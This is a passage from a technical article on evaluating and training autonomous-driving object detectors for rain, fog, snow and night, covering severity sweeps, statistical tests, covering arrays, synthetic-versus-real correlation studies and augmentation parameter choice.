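Night is clearly the hardest condition, but the zeros for fog are misleading. YOLO11m lost 10% of its AP for people in fog, and higher scores for buses and trucks cancelled this loss in the mAP, even though the foggy images contain only 23 buses. The night images contain only 22 trucks. YOLO11m found five of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 43% for the true share of trucks it detects at night.

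The two datasets also differ in location and camera, not just in weather. BDD100K was recorded on American roads and ACDC on Swiss ones. ACDC's own fair-weather pictures of the same places would have been a closer baseline.

### When weather tags mislead

Even within one dataset, images taken in different weather can show different objects. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found an example with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They sorted scans of snowy roads by the amount of falling snow, tested five car detectors on each group, and found that the detectors did better in heavier snow.

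When Yang and Bos filtered the snowflakes out of their own dataset, the AP rose by 6.7% on average, so falling snow does not help a detector. The AP was still higher for the scans with more snow, because the cars in them returned more laser points and were easier to detect. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 in this dataset and 0.73 in a second one. Snow lying on the cars probably explains the extra points, because it makes the cars slightly larger and scatters laser light back more evenly than smooth paint does.

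Camera tests can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose rain lowers the share of pedestrians that a detector finds by ten percentage points at every distance, but most of the rainy images come from narrow city streets, where people are closer to the car:

| | Found, near | Found, far | Share of pedestrians who are near | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 50% | 30% | 62% |
| Rain | 80% | 40% | 70% | 68% |

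If the engineer weights near and far objects equally in both conditions, the detector finds 70% of objects in clear weather and 60% in rain. The overall rate is higher in rain only because the mix of near and far objects differed between the two conditions. A similar difference in distance or size may also have masked losses in fog in the test by Mahin and colleagues, who break their results down only by class.

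### Sweeping severity on the same photographs

Augmented copies avoid this problem because they show the same people at the same distances as the originals, so any difference in the detector's output must come from the augmentation. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) applies the same principle to drone detection, using the same scenes rendered in both clear and bad weather. The simulated weather mainly made detectors miss drones and caused few false alarms.

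Comparing the model's results on each photograph with and without simulated fog isolates the effect of the simulation, including its errors. If a faulty depth map leaves rims around pedestrians, the measured drop in performance includes the effect of those rims. Testing the model on a third copy of each photograph, with only the contrast reduced, shows how much of the drop a much simpler change would have caused.

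In a severity sweep, the engineer raises one factor step by step, as Halder and colleagues did with rendered rain, and records for every labelled object whether the detector still finds it. If the vanishing ratio is acceptable at a visibility of 300 m but not at 150 m, a test at 200 m narrows down the limit. The result is in metres and can be written directly into the ODD. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that general corruption benchmarks typically use fixed steps instead.

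For effects without a physical unit, real images can at least set plausible limits. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow until selected image statistics lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles measured in real bad-weather images. This rules out clearly unrealistic settings but does not show that models respond to the simulated rain as they do to real rain.

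Results for single objects can be erratic. A detector may find a pedestrian at one fog density, miss the same person at a slightly higher one and find them again at the next. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), this brittleness makes it hard to show from a sample of tests that a model works across the whole ODD. Averages over many objects are steadier, but they give little information about any one encounter.

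To find out where the losses occur, the engineer groups the objects by class, distance and height in pixels. The effects of distance and pixel height are easy to confuse because distant objects also look small. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 m tall at 50 m and a child 1.1 m tall at 32 m are both about 34 pixels high. In fog with a visibility of 150 m, the adult keeps 37% of the original contrast and the child 53%. If the detector loses adults at that distance much more often than children at theirs, the faded contrast is the likely cause. If it loses both equally often, their small size in the image may matter more.

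The model may still predict boxes for some of the missed objects, but with confidence that has dropped just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold in bad weather would recover these objects but also let through more false boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates this approach.

### Checking that a loss is more than chance

Suppose a detector finds 700 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear photographs. After the engineer adds lens flare, it loses 60 of them but finds 20 that it missed before:

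| | Found with flare | Missed with flare |
|---|---|---|
| Found without flare | 640 | 60 |
| Missed without flare | 20 | 280 |

The net loss is 40 pedestrians, or four percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 920 pedestrians whose result did not change. If flare had no systematic effect, each of the other 80 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test statistic is

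$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = 20$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

If the 700 and 660 detections came from two separate sets of 1,000 pedestrians, the same difference would have a p-value of about 0.055 and would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because differences between the pedestrians no longer add noise.

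The test is valid only if the pedestrians are independent, but ten people in one photograph share the same flare. Repeatedly drawing whole images at random, or whole drives if the images come from video, gives a safer estimate of the uncertainty. A large grid also produces false alarms. Six effects, five severities, four classes and three distance ranges make 360 tests, and about 18 would be significant at the 5% level even if none of the effects changed the model's performance. The engineer should therefore repeat the test on new photographs before accepting a weak spot.

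### Combining several conditions

A model may cope with fog and with drops on the lens but fail when both occur together. Five factors at three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A covering array is a much shorter list of tests that still contains every pair of levels at least once. For this case, 11 tests are enough:

| Test | Fog | Rain | Wet road | Flare | Drops on lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
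| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Level 0 means the effect is absent, 1 means it is moderate, and 2 means it is strong. For any two columns, all nine combinations of levels appear in the list.

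Tests 6 and 11 combine rain with a dry road, which is hardly realistic. Removing the rain from these two tests leaves two pairs of rain and lens drops uncovered. Two extra tests on a wet road cover them, bringing the total to 13. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software in simulation, handles such constraints automatically. It found situations in which Baidu's Apollo driving software hit crossing pedestrians.

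*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real software in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of failures. This figure may well not apply to neural networks, where several mild effects may add up gradually. The 11 tests contain at most 110 of the 270 possible combinations of three levels, so it is useful to add random tests.

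Engineers can also use this kind of coverage to look for gaps in real test data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of valid combinations that appear in a dataset. For example, a set of real images may include fog and low sun but no wet roads at night.

The reduction matters more when each test takes longer. If augmenting and evaluating one image takes a second, testing all 243 combinations on 500 photographs takes about 34 hours, which is feasible. But ten factors at five levels would give almost 10 million combinations.

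### Searching for the worst setting

For larger grids, a program can use the results so far to choose the next test. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), such a search needs a range for each parameter, a fitness function that measures how badly the system does, and a rule for when a test counts as failed. For a detector, the fitness could be the rise in the vanishing ratio on a fixed set of photographs.

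*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a common method. A program tests a few settings and fits a statistical model that predicts the results for the rest and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests a setting where the predicted failure is severe or the uncertainty is high, updates the model and repeats the process until it reaches the limit on testing.

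Such a search is most useful when failures are rare and there are many parameters. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), random sampling of four parameters found almost no hazardous points. The map of the hazardous region based on these samples scored only 0.029 out of 1.

*PerturbationDrive* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for test cases in which the car strays far from its lane. Each case combines a road shape with a type and strength of image perturbation, and the algorithm keeps the most harmful cases and varies them. The default settings allow up to 7,500 evaluations. The perturbation types must be ranked by effect before the search, so that a small step leads to a type with a similar effect.

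It is more useful to search for the mildest setting at which the model fails than for the worst setting. Vehicles will probably encounter the mildest one more often, and if every effect only makes detection harder, the worst setting is just the maximum of every effect, which can be found without a search. Some of the failures found may come from faults in the simulation, such as fog so dense that it completely hides the labelled pedestrians, so someone has to look at the images. The settings that reveal failures are not necessarily the best ones for training.

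### Thirty-eight perturbations and two driving systems

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested how 32 kinds of image perturbation affect two driver-assistance systems. They started with 38 kinds from the literature, in eight groups that include noise, blur, weather and colour changes. They left out those that produced invalid driving scenes, such as an upside-down road, and one that was too slow. For each perturbation, they increased the strength until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five steps.

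At component level, they tested the segmentation model SegFormer on rendered images from Virtual KITTI. At system level, they let DAVE-2, a network that steers and controls the speed directly from camera images, drive in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The table shows a selection of the results, averaged over the five strengths:

| Perturbation | mIoU of SegFormer | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
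|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, badly damaged segmentation but hardly affected driving. Snow hardly affected segmentation but badly impaired driving in Udacity, though it did little harm in Donkey Car. The conditions in which a model fails therefore depend on the model, the task and the test environment. The results do not show how segmentation errors lead to driving errors, because the two tasks used different networks.

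The averages also don't reflect the effect of severity. In fog, SegFormer's mIoU ranged from 0.67 to 0.29, and the average of 0.56 does not show the severity at which it starts to drop.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both networks further on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's mIoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2 completed 57% of its drives in fog, up from 14%, and 78% in rain, up from 42%, although its steering became less smooth in most conditions. The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, probably contains a misprint. Judging by the number of failed drives, the 5% should be 50%.

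Some of these gains may not come from the perturbations. The extra training used a new street scene for SegFormer and new roads for DAVE-2, and both networks also improved in clear weather, SegFormer from 0.66 to 0.72 and DAVE-2 from 64% to 78%. A control network trained on the same new images without perturbations would have shown how much the perturbations contributed. The perturbations were simple corruptions, with fog that only reduces contrast and saturation, so any gains they produced in rendered fog and rain did not require a physical model of either.

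### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

Two papers compare how segmentation models score on artificial and on real bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) uses 15 simple corruptions at medium strength. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu et al., ECCV 2024) uses generated images. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues trained an add-on that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion follow the segmentation maps of Cityscapes, then added words such as "snow" or "night" to the prompt. Every pixel in the resulting images is new, but the layout of the street and its labels stay the same.

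Both groups took models trained only on Cityscapes and calculated the correlation between their mIoU on the artificial images and on ACDC. A correlation of 1 means that the artificial scores predict the real ones perfectly, up to a fixed scale and offset. Loiseau and colleagues tested 40 models and also calculated how well the ordinary Cityscapes score predicts the real one:

| Real condition in ACDC | Clear Cityscapes images | Simple corruption | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Larger generator (SDXL) | Physics-based fog |
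|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Rain | 0.64 | – | 0.86 | 0.90 | – |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | – |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.84 | – |

The values for simple corruptions come from Agnihotri and colleagues, who used different models, so small differences between that column and the others mean little. The models' average scores over all 15 corruptions correlated with their scores on ACDC at 0.76, which they consider strong enough to make the corruptions a reliable proxy. However, the correlation may largely be due to better models doing better on all images. Agnihotri and colleagues did not compare the average score with the clear-weather score, which in the other study predicts performance in real fog about as well.

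The results for individual conditions are more mixed. Simple simulated snow predicts the ranking in real snow well, although it looks quite different to a person. Simple simulated fog predicts the ranking in real fog poorly, and images overlaid with frost do better, at 0.68. The corruption used for night makes images brighter, so its low value is unsurprising.

The physics-based fog comes from the simulator used to make Foggy Cityscapes. Its correlation of 0.82 is much higher than the simple fog's, but only slightly above the 0.78 for clear images. With 40 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.78 runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.88, so this comparison does not show that the physics helped. Fog may be a poor test case because a model's clear-weather score already predicts its performance there quite well. The clear-weather score predicts little about performance at night, and the generated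 images are far more informative. About 500 of them were enough for a stable result.

A high correlation means that the artificial images rank models correctly, which helps an engineer choose between them, but the size of the losses can still differ. In fog, the models scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on the artificial images and 0.5 to 0.8 on the real ones. A severity sweep is meant to find the visibility at which a model starts to fail, and neither study tested whether this is the same in simulated and real fog. Testing it would require real images with measured visibility.

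*Failure or Drift?* (2026) reports a similar limit for programs that track a camera's position from its images. In simulated rain, fog and low light, one of two trackers did better than the other. It also did better on real drives in rain and in winter, but worse on a cloudy evening. The simulated evening changed only brightness and contrast. None of the simulations predicted the size of the real errors.

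## Choosing the augmentation parameters

Once tests have shown that a detector fails in rain, the engineer has to decide what kind of rain to simulate for its training. A rain augmentation has settings for the rain rate, the size of the drops and the reflectivity of the road, and a flare augmentation has at least one for the strength of the flare. There are four ways to choose them:

| Basis of the choice | What it requires | Cost of trying one setting | Main weakness |
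|---|---|---|---|
| Visual impression | a person and some sample images | minutes | a convincing image may teach the network nothing |
| Measured weather | data on rain, visibility, road or lens | almost none | typical weather may be too mild to train on |
| Score of the trained model | labelled real images of the condition | a full training run | high cost, and overfitting to a few real images |
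| Features inside a network | unlabelled real images of the condition | one pass over a few hundred images | similar features do not guarantee useful training |

### Visual impression and measured weather

Assion and colleagues set the parameters of A-BDD by eye and leave a more systematic method to future research. Visual inspection catches obvious errors quickly, but a person can only judge whether an image looks as if it was taken in rain.

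Engineers can base some of the settings on weather data. Volk and colleagues started from climate research that puts extreme hourly rainfall in Europe at up to 40 mm, and simulated rates up to 80 mm per hour to cover even the worst cases. They took the drop sizes on the windscreen from a published distribution, with mean radii from 0.3 to 0.8 mm. Weather stations do not record road roughness or windscreen dirt, so for reflections and flare the engineer would have to measure roads and lenses or judge by eye.

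Even with good data, simulating each rain rate as often as it occurs would be a mistake. In rain of 2 mm per hour, an object 100 m away keeps about 95% of its contrast. If most rain in the ODD is this light, most of the simulated images will hardly differ from the originals. Measurements are therefore more useful for setting the limits of a range than for choosing the values within it.

### From critical settings to a training range

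Volk and colleagues narrowed their parameter range by first testing detectors that had not been trained for rain. They combined nine rain rates, five angles of falling rain and eight brightness levels into 360 settings and applied each to 468 KITTI images. This required about 168,000 augmented images but no training. In the worst case, with 80 mm of rain per hour and a quarter of the original brightness, the AP of Faster R-CNN fell from 50.4% to 2.9%.

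Only rain above 30 mm per hour and brightness below 100% seriously impaired the detectors, so Volk and colleagues limited the training images to rain of 30 to 80 mm per hour and brightness of 40% to 100%. They drew random values within these limits for each image. They left out the darkest images, where the detectors did worst, because training worked better without them. They give no figures for this and do not say which images they tested it on.

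If the rain rates were drawn evenly, four fifths of the simulated images show heavier rain than the hourly extreme of 40 mm. This is defensible because rain can exceed its hourly average for a few minutes, and the unaltered KITTI photographs still made up half of the training set. But the range reflects the rain rates that made detection difficult rather than typical weather.

The upper limit on the simulated rain rate may matter less than it seems. Halder and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on simulated rain of up to 100 mm per hour. At that rate it scored 64.5%, compared with 60.9% without the extra training. At 200 mm per hour, which was outside its training range, it scored 62.4% against 55.4%, so its advantage almost doubled. Tremblay and colleagues also found an improvement at 200 mm per hour with their hybrid rain. In both cases the same simulator produced the training and test images,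 so results could differ in real cloudbursts.

Recent work also mixes severities. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) trains segmentation models on a set of images, 9% of which show simulated rain at several intensities. With a mixture, engineers don't have to search for a single best rain rate, but they can't tell from a single training run which intensities helped.

### Optimising the score of the trained model

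The most direct method is to train a model with each candidate setting and keep the setting that gives the best model. Hammam and colleagues call this hyperparameter optimisation and name drop size, drop density and reflectivity as parameters to adjust. It has two nested loops:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; S\big(w(\theta),\, D_{\text{real}}\big), \qquad w(\theta) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i \ell\big(f_w(a_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

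The inner loop, on the right, is ordinary training. The augmentation $a_\theta$ with parameters θ changes the clear photographs $x_i$, and training adjusts the weights *w* of the model $f_w$ to minimise the loss ℓ between its output and the labels $y_i$. The outer loop tests the trained model on labelled real images $D_{\text{real}}$, for example of rain, records its score *S* and chooses the next θ.

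The outer loop should score each model on real images. If the engineer used images augmented with the same θ instead, the search would favour the mildest rain, because a model does best on images that have hardly changed. But with only 20 real foggy photographs, a search through 100 settings would probably pick one that happens to suit those photographs rather than foggy scenes in general.

A grid search tries every combination of a few levels of each parameter. Three parameters at five levels each require 125 training runs. At four hours per run, that is 500 hours on one graphics processor, and a fourth parameter with five levels raises it to 2,500. Training results also depend partly on chance, for example on the order of the images, and repeating each setting three times to account for this would triple the computing time.

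Bayesian optimisation can replace the grid here, as it can in the search for failures. A common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score yet:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; S(\theta) - S_{\text{best}}\big)\big]$$

Suppose the best mIoU so far is 52.0%. The statistical model predicts 51.8% for light rain, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 51.5% for heavier rain, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The expected improvement is about 0.001 points for the light rain and 0.13 for the heavier rain, so the program tries the heavier rain even though its predicted score is lower. A search limited to 30 runs would take 120 hours instead of 500, but it might miss the best setting.

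Grid search is still useful because all its runs can take place at the same time on different machines, whereas Bayesian optimisation needs earlier results to choose the next settings. A grid also shows whether neighbouring settings perform almost as well as the best one. If they don't, the best result is more likely to be due to chance.

Hammam and colleagues note that optimising a whole training strategy takes a lot of computation, and they recommend experiments that vary only a few factors. They conclude that optimising the parameters can bring further gains, which is plausible. However, while they report results for models trained with rain augmentations, none compare optimised with unoptimised parameters.

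### Matching the features inside a network

Hammam and colleagues also describe a method that they call latent space optimisation, which avoids training the detector for every setting. It relies on the detector's features, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute from an image. For fog, the method works as follows:

1. The engineer runs the detector on real clear and real foggy images and stores the features from an intermediate layer.
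2. A small classifier learns to tell from these features whether an image is clear or foggy.
3. A program adds simulated fog to clear photographs with various settings and runs the detector on the results. The classifier then shows which settings produce features that it assigns to fog.
4. The program adjusts the most promising settings further, and the engineer uses them to train the detector.

In formal terms, step 3 can look for the parameters with the highest average fog probability:

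$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(h(a_\theta(x_i))\big)$$

Here *h* gives the features of an image, *c* is the probability of fog according to the classifier, and *n* is the number of photographs. Testing 125 settings on 500 photographs takes 62,500 passes through the detector. A single fine-tuning run of 30 epochs (complete passes through the training set) on A-BDD's 1,820 photographs takes 54,600 passes, each of which also involves computing and applying updates to the weights. The whole search therefore takes less computation than one such run. It also doesn't need outlines or boxes drawn on the foggy images.

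The method has two likely pitfalls. If the clear images come from BDD100K and the foggy ones from ACDC, the classifier may learn to recognise the camera instead of the fog. Using ACDC's fair-weather pictures of the same places as the clear images would prevent this. The classifier may also assign ever higher probabilities to ever denser fog, in which case the search ends at a setting where the pedestrians are invisible. Searching for settings whose average probability equals that of real fog within the ODD would be safer. Hammam and colleagues give no separate result for latent space optimisation, so it remains a proposal.

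Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Sensor Transfer*, tested a related idea for camera effects. They took the five effects from their earlier work and tried to make rendered street scenes from the game *Grand Theft Auto* match the camera of a real dataset. For each effect, a small network turns 200 random numbers into parameter values. The program applies all five effects to a rendered image and feeds the result and a real photograph into the image classifier VGG-16, whose weights stay fixed. It then compares the features in the first ten layers:

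$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{10} \left\lVert G_j(y) - G_j(\hat{y}) \right\rVert_F^2$$

Here *y* is the real image and *ŷ* the augmented one. The Gram matrix $G_j$ measures how strongly each pair of features in layer *j* occurs together, regardless of where in the image. Two photographs of different streets can therefore have similar matrices if their colours, noise and contrast are similar. The small networks learn to reduce *L*. Because the formulas for the camera effects are differentiable, the program can calculate which way to change each parameter without testing a grid of values. This calculation would be harder for a simulator that places individual raindrops.

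To test the result, Carlson and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 10,000 rendered images, with or without augmented copies. The table shows the AP for cars on real photographs, in per cent:

| Training images | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered images only | 51.0 | 30.1 |
| With effects from ranges chosen by people | 48.9 | 34.9 |
| With learned effects | 52.7 | 35.5 |

On KITTI, the hand-chosen ranges made performance worse, probably because the group chose them by looking at daytime scenes, while half of the new images show night. On Cityscapes, the hand-chosen ranges gave most of the gain that the learned parameters gave.

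The learned parameters hardly vary. The exposure shift for KITTI is 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.003, whereas the hand-chosen range runs from −0.6 to 1.2. A nearly constant setting may suit a single camera, but rain and fog vary from one drive to the next. The test photographs, without their labels, had also served as the model for the camera effects. Testing on a separate set of KITTI photographs would have shown whether the gain carries over to new images from the same camera.

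### A-BDD as a coarse grid search

Assion and colleagues trained a model on each of A-BDD's settings, though they did not optimise them. With seven recipes at five levels each, this amounts to a coarse grid search. They fine-tuned a separate copy of DeepLabv3, a segmentation model already trained on BDD100K, on each of the 35 sets for 30 epochs, using only the augmented images. They did the same with their 15 Albumentations sets. The 50 runs processed about 2.7 million images in total.

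Before fine-tuning, the model had an mIoU of 61.43% on BDD100K and 50.67% on real rain from ACDC. The 35 fine-tuned copies scored as follows on the same rain images:

| Recipe | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | 51.68 | 52.09 | 51.41 | 52.02 | 51.62 | 51.76 |
| Wet street and lens droplets | 51.42 | 51.03 | 51.00 | 50.67 | 51.56 | 51.14 |
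| Shadow and sun glare | 51.20 | 50.78 | 50.93 | 51.31 | 50.68 | 50.98 |
| Overcast | 50.84 | 51.00 | 51.22 | 50.91 | 50.31 | 50.86 |
| Puddles | 50.56 | 50.62 | 50.41 | 50.82 | 50.84 | 50.65 |
| Dense fog | 50.71 | 50.24 | 50.47 | 50.15 | 49.30 | 50.17 |
| Rain composition | 50.76 | 50.68 | 49.86 | 49.64 | 48.37 | 49.86 |

The best set, rain streaks at level 2, improved the mIoU by 1.42 percentage points, which Assion and colleagues report as a 2.8% gain relative to the baseline. The heaviest rain composition lowered the mIoU by 2.30 points, so a badly chosen severity reduced it by more than the best set improved it.

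The scores for the rain composition fall steadily as its severity rises. The strongest images combine fog, streaks, reflections and drops on the lens, and some inherited labels probably mark objects that these effects hide. The fine-tuning included no unaltered photographs to offset these images. Hammam and colleagues also suspect that augmentations too far from the real images limited the performance of one of their detectors. The low scores for dense fog are less surprising because the test images show rain, so they do not measure how well the fog sets prepare a model for real fog.

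For rain streaks, the level makes little difference. The five overcast sets also have similar Inception-v3 features, with FID values to ACDC rain between 120 and 123, yet their scores range from 50.31% to 51.22%. With only one run per set, differences of half a point could probably arise by chance.

An engineer may also care more about particular classes than about the average. With the best set, the scores for walls, traffic lights, buses and motorcycles each rose by more than 10%. Optimising the score for "person" instead of the mIoU might lead to a different setting.

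### Does similarity to real rain predict the gain?

Engineers could choose parameters without any training if FID or CMMD, the two distances between sets of images, predicted which setting trains best. Across the 35 sets, Assion and colleagues found that mIoU correlated with FID at −0.77 and with CMMD at −0.53, so a smaller distance to real ACDC rain tended to go with a higher score. They conclude that FID in particular can be a good predictor of how useful synthetic data will be.

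The published scores make it possible to test how much the FID result depends on a few extreme sets:

| Sets included | Correlation of FID with mIoU |
|---|---|
| All 35 sets of A-BDD | −0.77 |
| Without the two farthest from real rain | −0.52 |
| Without the six whose FID is above 140 | about 0 |
| All 50 sets, including Albumentations | −0.46 |

The six sets with an FID above 140, the three densest fogs and the three heaviest rain compositions, all lowered the model's score. Among the other 29 sets, FID does not predict which one trains the model best. The five sets closest to real rain average 50.80%, barely above the baseline, while the best set is only the 22nd closest. One Albumentations fog set is the farthest of all 50 sets from real rain, but training on it gave a higher score than training on 28 of the 35 A-BDD sets. FID can therefore help identify some excessive settings, but not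 the best one.

CMMD may do better. The mislabelling makes its values unreliable for the ten rain-composition and wet-street sets. Without those sets, the correlation is −0.73, and it is still about −0.5 if the two densest fogs are also left out. Of the remaining sets, the two closest to real rain are the rain streaks at levels 1 and 2, which rank third and first in training. However, this mostly reflects the success of a single recipe, since the five levels of each recipe use the same photographs and similar effects.

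The choice of real images to compare against also matters. The rain-streak sets are farther from BDD100K's own rain images than clear photographs are, so an engineer who chose settings by that distance would have rejected the recipe that worked best on ACDC.

The weather classifier that Assion and colleagues trained is an even poorer guide. It assigned the most rain labels to the heaviest Albumentations rain set, but fine-tuning on that set gave the lowest score of all 50 models, 48.13%. In the best set, it labelled only 54 of 800 images as rain. This is a reason for caution about latent space optimisation, but not a direct test of it, because the classifier used features from VGG16 rather than from the segmentation model.

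### Choosing and reporting on the same images

Assion and colleagues tested each model on ACDC's rain images after each of the 30 epochs and reported the best result as the model's score. The baseline was a single model and had only one try.

This inflates the gains. If a model's score fluctuated from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, without any real improvement, the best of 30 independent values would be about 0.6 points above the average. The actual effect is probably smaller because successive epochs are not independent, but 15 of the 23 A-BDD sets that beat the baseline did so by less than 0.6 points. Picking the best of the 35 sets on the same images further biases the headline figure of 52.09%.

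The sun-glare sets contain no rain, yet all five scored above the baseline on real rain, and on average they did better than the puddle sets. The six Albumentations sun sets also beat the baseline. Part of the gain may therefore come from the choice of epoch, the further training itself, or more varied brightness and colour. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the 1,820 unaltered photographs, with the best epoch chosen in the same way, would have separated these causes from the effect of the weather, but the published results include no such run.

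Comparisons between recipes are more trustworthy, because the choice of epoch favours them all similarly. Every rain-streak set scored higher than every overcast set, and the averages differ by 0.9 points. Since both recipes include the overcast effect, the streaks seem to have helped. It is less clear whether their physical accuracy mattered. The lightest Albumentations rain, which has much simpler streaks, reached 51.07%, but it also differs from A-BDD in severity and background, so the gap can't be attributed to physical accuracy alone.

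To avoid the bias, an engineer can divide the real rain images into two groups by location, use one to choose the parameters and the epoch, and test only the final model on the other. Volk and colleagues came closer to this procedure by searching for critical settings on 468 KITTI images and keeping a separate set of 2,062 labelled photographs of real rain for the final test.

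## Training on augmented images

Training on simulated rain can make a detector better in rain but worse in clear weather, where most vehicles do most of their driving. After choosing the rain parameters, the engineer has to decide which model to start from, which of its layers to change and how much simulated rain to include in the training data.

### From the starting model to the validation set

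Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a large general dataset, because a few thousand driving photographs are too few to train a network from scratch. Hammam and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN from the software library PyTorch. Its backbone, the part that computes features from the image, had been trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and the complete detector had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The choice of backbone may matter a great deal, since *Robust Onion* (2026) attributes improvements in the robustness of detectors mainly to the backbone rather than to the layers that draw the boxes. A newer backbone may lose less accuracy in rain even without augmented training images, so gains measured on an older one such as ResNet50 may not carry over.

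Freezing a layer, which means leaving its weights unchanged during fine-tuning, guards against forgetting. Engineers commonly freeze the early layers, those closest to the image, because they compute general features such as edges. This may be the wrong choice for rain. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that when the pixels themselves change, as in image corruption, tuning only the early layers can work better than tuning all layers or only the later ones. *Robust Onion* also found that noisy and clean images differ most in the early layers.

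Freezing more layers does not reliably prevent forgetting either. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning harms a detector's ability to find objects outside its new task. For two of four detector types, the damage grew with the number of layers trained. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern on one dataset, but on the other, training the fewest layers did the most damage. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector that reached state-of-the-art scores with its whole backbone frozen. Hammam and colleagues froze some backbone layers but do not say which.

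Mixing real and augmented images in a suitable ratio guards against a model that works well only in simulated rain, but the best published ratios differ widely. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) mixed photographs with rendered scenes and got the best results with one synthetic image for every two real ones. It also cites a study in which accuracy peaked at four synthetic images for every real one. The training set in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) has 2,500 ordinary images and 625 generated images each for rain, fog and snow.

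Adding augmented images also lengthens training, which can distort a comparison of different ratios of augmented to real images. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), on recognising bubbles in laboratory images, avoids this by always training on 2,240 images and varying only the synthetic share. Accuracy hardly changed up to a synthetic share of 25%, was still above 99% at 75%, and dropped markedly only when there were no real images.

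Another option is to fix the share of real images in each batch, the group of images the model processes before each weight update. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) uses ten synthetic images for every real one but fills half of each batch with real images. Each real image then appears ten times as often as each synthetic one, which keeps the synthetic images from dominating training.

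Hammam and colleagues also put each photograph in the same batch as its own augmented copies, to prevent drastic changes in the weights. With three copies of every photograph, a random batch of four images contains no original in about 32% of cases (0.75⁴). Grouping guarantees one original in each batch, but at the cost of variety. If a batch contains *k* streets in *n* versions each, the variance of the gradient *g*, which determines the weight update, is roughly

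$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{kn}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between streets and $\sigma_a^2$ the variance between versions of the same street. Replacing four different streets with four versions of one street leaves the second term unchanged but makes the first four times as large. *Augment your batch* (Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by adding the copies to a larger batch, and reaches the same accuracy in fewer updates. *MultiGrain* (2019) reports better image classification even at the same batch size. Keeping the copies in the same batch seems to work better than spreading them over neighbouring batches. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) compared the two, and only the same-batch method kept improving as the number of copies grew.

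Loss weights control the influence of the augmented images without changing their number. Hammam and colleagues give augmented images the weight α and clear ones the weight 1 − α:

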